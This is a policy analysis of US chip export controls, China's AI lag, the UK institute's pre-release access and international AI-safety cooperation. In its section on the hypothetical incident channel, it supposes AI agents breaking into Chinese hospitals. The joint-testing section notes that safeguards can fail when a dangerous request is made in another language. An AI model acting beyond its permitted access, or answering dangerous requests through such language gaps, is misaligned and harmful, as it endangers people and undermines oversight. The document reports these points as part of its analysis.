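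The last cell would not be zero, since followers need time to copy. Epoch points out that even a company that understood a rival's new methods on the day of release might need three months to train its own model. Working out the methods usually takes longer. A small academic team took about seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes.

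The example also assumes that the leader's advantage applies equally to everything it does. But a Chinese company can concentrate its chips on one important training run, though only up to a point, because AI companies use most of their compute for experiments. Epoch found that MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not removed their need to experiment.

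### What the lag would be without controls

A lag of several months can have causes other than chip controls. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the frontier, twice as far behind as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, even though export controls don't limit Amazon's chip supply. The comparison is imperfect because Amazon may put a smaller share of its resources into open models than Moonshot does.

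Chip controls seem to have held back at least two Chinese AI companies more than a lack of money did, which is the obvious rival explanation for the lag. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. More recently, Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, so it apparently had the money but could not safely use the chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives a late-November price of $7.19 an hour for one type of Blackwell chip. At that price, the deal would have paid for about 2,400 chips for a year.

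But $150 million is a small sum by American standards. Epoch expects the leading American companies to have data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars. Controls leave a start-up like Moonshot with fewer chips than it can afford, but even without them it would buy far fewer than OpenAI because it has less money.

Talent probably contributes to the lag too. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after Epoch adjusts for the cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Lifting the chip controls would do little to change either.

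Software is harder to classify. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years because the software for Chinese chips is still unreliable. But developers would rarely have to use that software if they could buy all the Nvidia chips they wanted, so most of the time they lose to it is an effect of the controls.

China's government caused some of the chip shortage by blocking 600,000 H200s that the US government was willing to let in. Any lag caused by the lack of these chips is at most an indirect effect of the US controls.

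The history of the lag does not show how much of it the controls caused. According to SCSP's approximate reading of Epoch's index, the gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then rose to 9 by November 2025, with the controls in force throughout. The controls may have taken time to have an effect, since Chinese companies were still using chips they had bought earlier, but followers also catch up whenever they learn to copy an advance. SemiAnalysis describes such a cycle, in which DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024. SCSP accepts that Chinese engineers have made real progress and that benchmarks cannot distinguish this progress from gains due to distillation.

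Chinese executives' statements are useful but not neutral. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI said that the gap with the United States "may" be widening, a remark Epoch links to the shortage of compute. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. A company that blames chips may want Beijing to allow more imports, and one that praises domestic chips may want Beijing's favour.

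On this evidence, the controls could account for between almost none and about half a year of the lag, and a few months seems most likely. Without them, the best Chinese model would probably still trail, because copying takes time and American companies would still have more money and researchers. It might sometimes draw level, particularly just after a Chinese release. A few months' effect would not give American companies years for safety work, but it is longer than any delay they have disclosed making to a release or training run for safety.

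### A larger effect on use than on the best model

A shortage of compute affects the use of AI more directly than it affects the quality of the best model. Suppose American developers have 100 units of compute, Chinese developers have 10, and training a leading model takes 5. Both countries can train one, and the two models may be equally good. But the Americans then have 95 units left for customers, experiments and other models, while the Chinese have 5.

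RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) made a similar argument. It predicted that China would match American models that year, but argued that America's lead in total compute would matter more because that lead could drive economic change as well as technological leadership.

Many developers like Chinese models, but their popularity is little evidence of how much compute China has. In July 2026, Chinese models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among hundreds of models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). All five were open-weight, so companies outside China could run them on American chips. The ranking also leaves out most use of models such as Claude, which customers usually get elsewhere.

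Low prices help explain the demand. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. If DeepSeek's price is low because its model needs little compute, China can serve many more users with the chips it has. The price may also be low because profits are thin, which would not help China serve more users with the same chips.

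Over time, limits on use could also hold back the best Chinese models, because companies increasingly use AI to do AI research. Epoch thinks this could widen the gap in abilities even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

### What should happen after November 2026

The first delays came before the new rule on rented chips could have had much effect. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation had partly caused the delay, and that the chip rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which is a quarter of the size. The company says it performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If that is true, shortages are also pushing Z.ai to use its compute more efficiently.

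Moonshot's forecast is the most specific. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the company expects the usual six months between its major models to become a year or more if it loses all overseas compute. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, so K4 might then arrive in mid-2027 instead of around January. If K4 had only the abilities planned for January, it would be six months further behind on release. China's overall lag might grow by less, because another Chinese company could release a better model in the meantime.

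But Moonshot may not lose all its overseas compute. According to 陳, the company has rented more compute in Europe and plans to discuss training on Chinese chips. The rule also covers European data centres, but Moonshot's suppliers there could get licences or stay below the threshold.

The restrictions on distillation make the effect of the chip rule harder to measure, because both began to bite at about the same time. Moonshot has already responded to the first by learning from Google's and Meta's models instead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, as Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, reports. But a shortage of chips and a shortage of good answers should leave different traces:

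| | If compute matters most | If distillation matters most | If neither matters much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K4 | Mid-2027 or later | On time if Google's and Meta's models are good enough teachers | Around January 2027 |
| Companies that slip most | Those that rent most abroad | Those that relied most on Claude and GPT | No clear pattern |
| Skills that fall behind | Most of them | Mainly reasoning, coding and tool use | None in particular |
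| Access for Chinese users | Higher prices or tighter limits | Little change | Little change |
| General lag by late 2027 | Well above three months | Longer, especially on private benchmarks | Still about three months |

Existing data centres have until February 2027 to get a licence, and training a large model takes months, so models released before that spring will provide little evidence about the rule's effect. If Chinese models fall further behind later in 2027, and the companies that rented the most compute abroad fall behind the most, supporters of the controls will have good evidence that compute was the bottleneck. If Moonshot trains K4 on Chinese chips and releases it only slightly late, opponents will have a strong case that the rule mainly gave Huawei more business.

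BIS may soon have better evidence than anyone else, because licence applications should give it a first systematic record of how much advanced compute Chinese companies want to rent abroad. If it published the totals and the number of applications it approved, researchers could compare companies that kept their compute with similar ones that lost it.

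## Does cooperation between governments hold when their interests conflict?

Chip controls depend on the other countries that make chipmaking machines, and the UK institute can test American models only while Washington allows it. Both arrangements require a government to give up something it values, such as export sales or a head start, partly for another country's benefit. In autumn 2026 the United States and Britain, which have the closest partnership in AI testing, disagreed about who should see a new model first.

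### Seventeen days

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of partners without first giving it to the UK institute. The Financial Times said this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Comparable American organisations did get the model. Anthropic gave no reason, and British officials feared that American AI companies were turning protectionist.

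A likely reason is that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until US agencies had tested them, as Politico reported on 24 September. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed it the next day.

Anthropic appears to have complied. It said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the government to widen access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports a second refusal by Anthropic that month, when it launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. OpenAI's response is less clear. It launched two models the same day and would not comment on the request, but it had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before releasing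 it in early September.

A senior American official told Politico that partners had to wait for the models so that the government could secure US systems first, and also "because they're American companies". The first reason makes some sense for a model that is good at finding software flaws, because each new user is another possible leak. But Britain runs much of the same software and has the same need to prepare. The second reason is a claim about who owns the technology. The official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That fits the testing of GPT-6 Astra only if US agencies had finished with the model before the British got it.

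The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Lobbying is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it had failed in June. When Washington barred foreigners from Anthropic's models that month, a source close to Trump said there was "zero chance" of an exception for Britain (The Next Web, *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*). Reuters saw the reversal as a sign that the administration was softening towards international safety work (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*).

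The often-quoted 17 days run from one newspaper report to the other. By 11 October, Mythos 5.1 had been out for 40 days.

### Two parties can say no

The UK institute has always needed developers' consent, and it now evidently needs their government's too. A company whose models the White House took off the market in June has good reason to obey it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the June order as part of a broader shift towards treating access to frontier models as a national security issue.

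Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that depends on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing compulsory. A British law could require companies to submit models before selling them in Britain, but it would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations. The EU has a binding AI law, but its cybersecurity agency still needed months of talks to get the older Mythos 5, and in September it did not have Mythos 5.1.

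Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected more cases like this. He argued that the US government sees its AI lead as a security asset, so a British-led group of testers that relies on early access can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the case a "worrying precedent", partly because the UK institute has more capacity than the US centre. If he is right about capacity, the United States also loses something when it shuts the British out.

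The Next Web suggested judging the matter by the next launches. The evidence since then is encouraging in OpenAI's case, because the institute was able to test GPT-6.2 Astra with the model's cyber safeguards switched off.

A standing rule that American agencies go first would do less damage than a ban, but the British would still start a month later if those agencies took the full 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows. At Google's pace that autumn of four models in seven weeks, that delay would put the British about two models behind.

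Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer count on privileged access. They want it to put more effort into work that doesn't need unreleased models, such as ways to verify what an AI system is or what an agent has done. They also think Britain could act as an honest broker, because the institute belongs to neither AI superpower.

### What ten governments tested together

The international network of institutes began with much less sensitive work. In May 2024, governments meeting in Seoul agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said this would let institutes share findings, data and expertise. The network held its first meeting in San Francisco that November, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

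Its members have run three joint exercises:

| Exercise | What they tested | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1, on general knowledge, invented answers and use of several languages | How to run one test across several institutes |
| Early 2025 | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages and on cyber tasks | Safeguards varied by language, and AI systems that graded the answers needed human checks |
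| Mid-2025 | AI agents, on leaking private information, fraud and hacking | Mainly how to test agents consistently |

In the second exercise, the institutes wrote 6,000 new translated prompts, ran more than 130,000 cybersecurity prompts and set 40 longer hacking tasks, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The exercise addressed a weakness that a country working alone could easily miss. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language, and a laboratory staffed by English speakers may not notice.

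In the first two exercises, the institutes used models whose parameters anyone could download, so the work did not require any company to trust ten governments with an unreleased product or any government to give up an advantage. The exercises are good evidence that the institutes can work together, but they did not test whether a government would share something it wanted to keep.

### A new name without "safety"

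At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. A more technical name may have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network, though neither government has given that as the reason.

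The United States stayed in the network. Its standards agency, NIST, announced the network's first list of agreed practices in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. In July 2026, weeks after Washington had cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models, the network met in Seoul and completed its first full guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

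According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide covers choosing a test that suits its purpose, keeping settings and scoring comparable, getting a model to perform at its best, and keeping proper records. Like Inspect, the UK institute's shared test software, the guide makes different governments' results easier to compare.

Members also published papers on questions the guide leaves open. Canada's institute wants testers to be as open as possible about their methods but withhold details that would help attackers. France's institute advises testers who are short of time to first ask what decision the test will inform and which results would change it. This advice is sensible, but it also shows the limit of what the network does, since members can agree on how to measure a model's hacking skill and still disagree about how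 much is too much. Their next joint guidance is due to focus on agents.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The political summits changed more than the technical work did. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning of possible catastrophic harm from frontier AI. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks.

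France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and used it to announce €109 billion of investment. Vice President JD Vance said there that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration, but China signed it. *The new AI world order emerges in Paris* (2025) describes the powers as drifting away from each other and from the summits' original mission.

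India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, went further in the same direction. It focused mainly on spreading the benefits of AI, and companies announced large investments in data centres. More than 80 countries endorsed the final declaration, including China and, this time, the United States and Britain. But the declaration was voluntary and committed its signatories to little. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027.

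The drift is partly because many governments care more about getting AI than about restraining it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in consultations before a UN meeting on AI in Geneva in July 2026, governments were the only group to rank building up countries' own abilities first, while most other groups put safety first. A country with no frontier developer has little frontier development to slow down and a good deal to gain from chips, data centres and training.

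The Geneva meeting brought all 193 UN members together, and a panel of 40 scientists presented a report on AI's effects and risks. The panel chose not to recommend policies because its chairs thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. The United States had voted against appointing the panel but sent a White House adviser to the meeting, who spoke mainly about adoption and growth.

The United States and China have each been building their own group of countries. In June 2026, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and wants to host in Shanghai. Andy Burnham plans to put AI safety before the G20 in 2027, in an attempt to revive a subject that the summits have largely dropped.

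### The Dutch and Japanese bargain

Allied cooperation on chipmaking machines is harder to sustain because it costs companies money. ASML in the Netherlands competes with Nikon in Japan to sell machines for immersion lithography, the older technique that Chinese factories use for advanced chips. If the Netherlands alone restricted these machines, Nikon could take some of the orders, while ASML could take nearly all of them if Japan alone did.

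The United States reached an understanding with Japan and the Netherlands on chipmaking equipment exports in January 2023, though none of the three governments published the terms. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced immersion machines in September. The Dutch had kept ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, out of China since 2019.

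The delay between agreement and enforcement gave Chinese factories time to buy chipmaking machines. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 41% in 2024. Many of the machines were older models that the rules allowed, but Chinese engineers can make fairly advanced chips with some of them.

The United States then pressed for more, claiming authority in October 2023 over some older ASML machines going to advanced Chinese factories because they contained American parts. The Dutch took over the licensing of those machines in September 2024, which brought the two countries' rules closer together and left licensing decisions to the Dutch government. When BIS extended its rules to more foreign-made machines in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan because they had controls of their own.

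Servicing is still a weak point in the allied export controls. Chipmaking machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, and American companies face tighter limits than Dutch and Japanese competitors on servicing them in Chinese factories. In October 2025, the US House committee on competition with China reported that Chinese companies had bought $38 billion of equipment from the five leading toolmakers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. It partly blamed differences between the three countries' rules, which let Dutch and Japanese toolmakers sell to some Chinese customers that American ones could not supply.

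Some members of Congress want to force allies to eliminate those differences. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to adopt matching limits before the United States applied its own to their companies. The threat is credible because ASML's machines use American components. But it also makes the allies' cooperation look less voluntary, and a Dutch government that wants to control its own trade policy is less likely to agree voluntarily to the next restriction.

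The partnership has not broken down. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip and mineral supplies, in June 2026. Tanner and colleagues note that the group's founding declaration is not binding, so joining committed the Dutch to little. The allies have cooperated best on the most advanced chipmaking machines, where ASML has no competitor to take the sales the Dutch give up.

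### China's own association

China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. It is a network of existing universities, laboratories and state research bodies, though it looks like China's version of an AI safety institute. Members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Several members test models and study AI risks, but the association itself has no power over companies and acts largely as China's representative in discussions abroad.

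That gives foreign institutes an organisation to talk to, though not an obvious counterpart. A British tester who wants to know how a Chinese model behaved in a particular test may have to find the association member that ran it. The association also does not belong to the international network. In July 2026, the China Academy launched its own initiative, calling on organisations worldwide to pool their testing abilities and benchmarking resources. The two sides could therefore end up with separate standards for judging models.

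Governments with conflicting interests do have some contact. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as keeping the UK in touch with both the United States and China.

### A hotline for AI incidents

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Chinese side used them partly to complain about American restrictions, and no second round followed under Biden. But that November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

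In 2025 the US and Chinese governments discussed AI chips mainly as part of trade, alongside tariffs and rare earths. They discussed AI as a separate subject again in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the visit with making their approach to AI more pragmatic. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026) reports that economic officials met in New York on 20 September and discussed a channel for AI concerns.

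Five days later, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the Americans write "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese write "AI". The next exchange was due by the end of November. The leaders also agreed to speed up work on communications for military crises, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

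A channel for reporting AI incidents is the most concrete result of official US–China talks on AI so far. If an American company's agents broke into Chinese hospitals, for example, Chinese officials might suspect an attack by the US government, and a quick, believable explanation could stop them from retaliating. But the announcements do not say what counts as an incident or how soon a government must report one, and the channel does not limit either country's models.

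The news came a day after Politico revealed that the White House was keeping models from the British. The two decisions can be reconciled, because a warning about an accident gives a rival little advantage, while early access to a powerful hacking model is very valuable.

### Talking without governments

Unofficial meetings have produced more detailed agreement. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from China and the West, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines, including a ban on AI systems copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval. In Shanghai in July 2025, they called on developers to show before release that their systems would stay under human control.

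In April 2025, more than 100 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Tsinghua, met in Singapore and agreed on a list of research priorities. They argued that competitors can share some safety research because none gains from another's accident. Brookings and Tsinghua have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019.

None of these participants can commit a government. Such talks matter mainly if officials later need a definition or a test that both sides' experts have already discussed. It is hard to show that this has happened. The two governments' announcements in September used none of the scientists' red lines, though the idea of human control appears in both the scientists' statements and Xi's remarks.

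### Do chip controls bring China to the table?

Supporters of chip controls can argue that a country that expects to lose a race has more reason to agree to limit it. Washington could also offer to relax the controls in return for restraint. On this view, lifting them first would give up the United States' best leverage.

Opponents answer that the controls signal to Beijing that Washington wants to win. In an assurance game, China should hold back only if it thinks America will, and a policy designed to keep China permanently behind is unlikely to persuade it of that. Just Security observes that China's image as a champion of cooperation has taken shape in direct opposition to American export controls. An opinion article in China Daily warns that separate AI systems with fewer links between them would harm both safety and innovation.

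An agreement to limit training would probably require China to declare its advanced chips, some of which reached the country illegally. A Chinese company that declared those chips might expose its suppliers to American prosecution. But the paperwork that export licences require could help inspectors count chips if the United States and China ever agreed to a count.

The dates offer a rough check on both theories:

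| Period | Chip controls | Official contact on AI |
|---|---|---|
| October to November 2023 | Washington tightens them | China signs the Bletchley declaration two weeks later |
| May 2024 | Still in force | First formal talks, where China objects to them |
| November to December 2024 | Washington adds high-bandwidth memory | Two weeks earlier, the leaders agree on human control of nuclear weapons |
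| January to September 2026 | Washington allows sales of the H200 | The leaders discuss AI in May and announce a dialogue and channel in September |

China kept talking after Washington tightened the controls in 2023, so the controls do not make talks impossible. The best results came after Washington relaxed them in January 2026, which fits the opponents' view. But by then the two countries had also reached a trade truce, and AI models had become much better at hacking, which gave both governments another reason to talk. Four cases are too few to tell which of these changes led to the better results.

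The evidence that controls work as leverage is mixed too. In the H20 deal of July 2025, Washington traded away a chip restriction for rare-earth magnets, not for restraint on AI. The following month, the Financial Times reported that China wanted easier access to high-bandwidth memory as part of a trade deal. Beijing has since turned away H200 chips that it was free to buy. Washington therefore probably has more leverage from its controls on memory and chipmaking machines than from those on finished chips.

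So far the controls seem neither to have brought China to talks on AI safety nor to have kept it away. The United States could test whether they give it leverage by offering to relax a particular control in return for a particular safety commitment, such as outside testing of models before their parameters are published online. If China refused a generous offer, that would suggest the controls give little leverage. If it accepted, the controls would have helped secure a safety commitment, which neither side can yet show they have done.

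### Why methods last longer than access

Britain and the United States kept writing test guidance together in the same summer that Washington cut off British users of Anthropic's models. A government gives up no competitive advantage by explaining how it scores a test, and it benefits if other countries' results become easier to compare with its own. Talks between scientists and warnings about accidents also give up little competitive advantage.

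Early access to models is different because a few weeks with a new hacking model can be a military advantage. Washington restored British access, but as a favour it can withdraw. The Dutch and Japanese lose money every year by selling fewer chipmaking machines to China, and it has taken American pressure to keep extending the limits. The joint political commitment to safety that began at Bletchley has lasted least well because governments came to want other things from the summits, even though signing a declaration requires almost nothing of them.

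Cooperation that requires little sacrifice could still prepare governments for more demanding cooperation. Since the leading Chinese models are open-weight, testers in Britain, the United States and China could run the same dangerous-capability tests on one of them and compare results without sharing secrets. Britain and the United States did their part of such an exercise when they evaluated Kimi K3 in July 2026. If Chinese testers repeated the evaluation and found the same weak safeguards, the two sides would agree on a finding about a Chinese model. China would then ask to do the same with an American model, which would be a harder request to grant.
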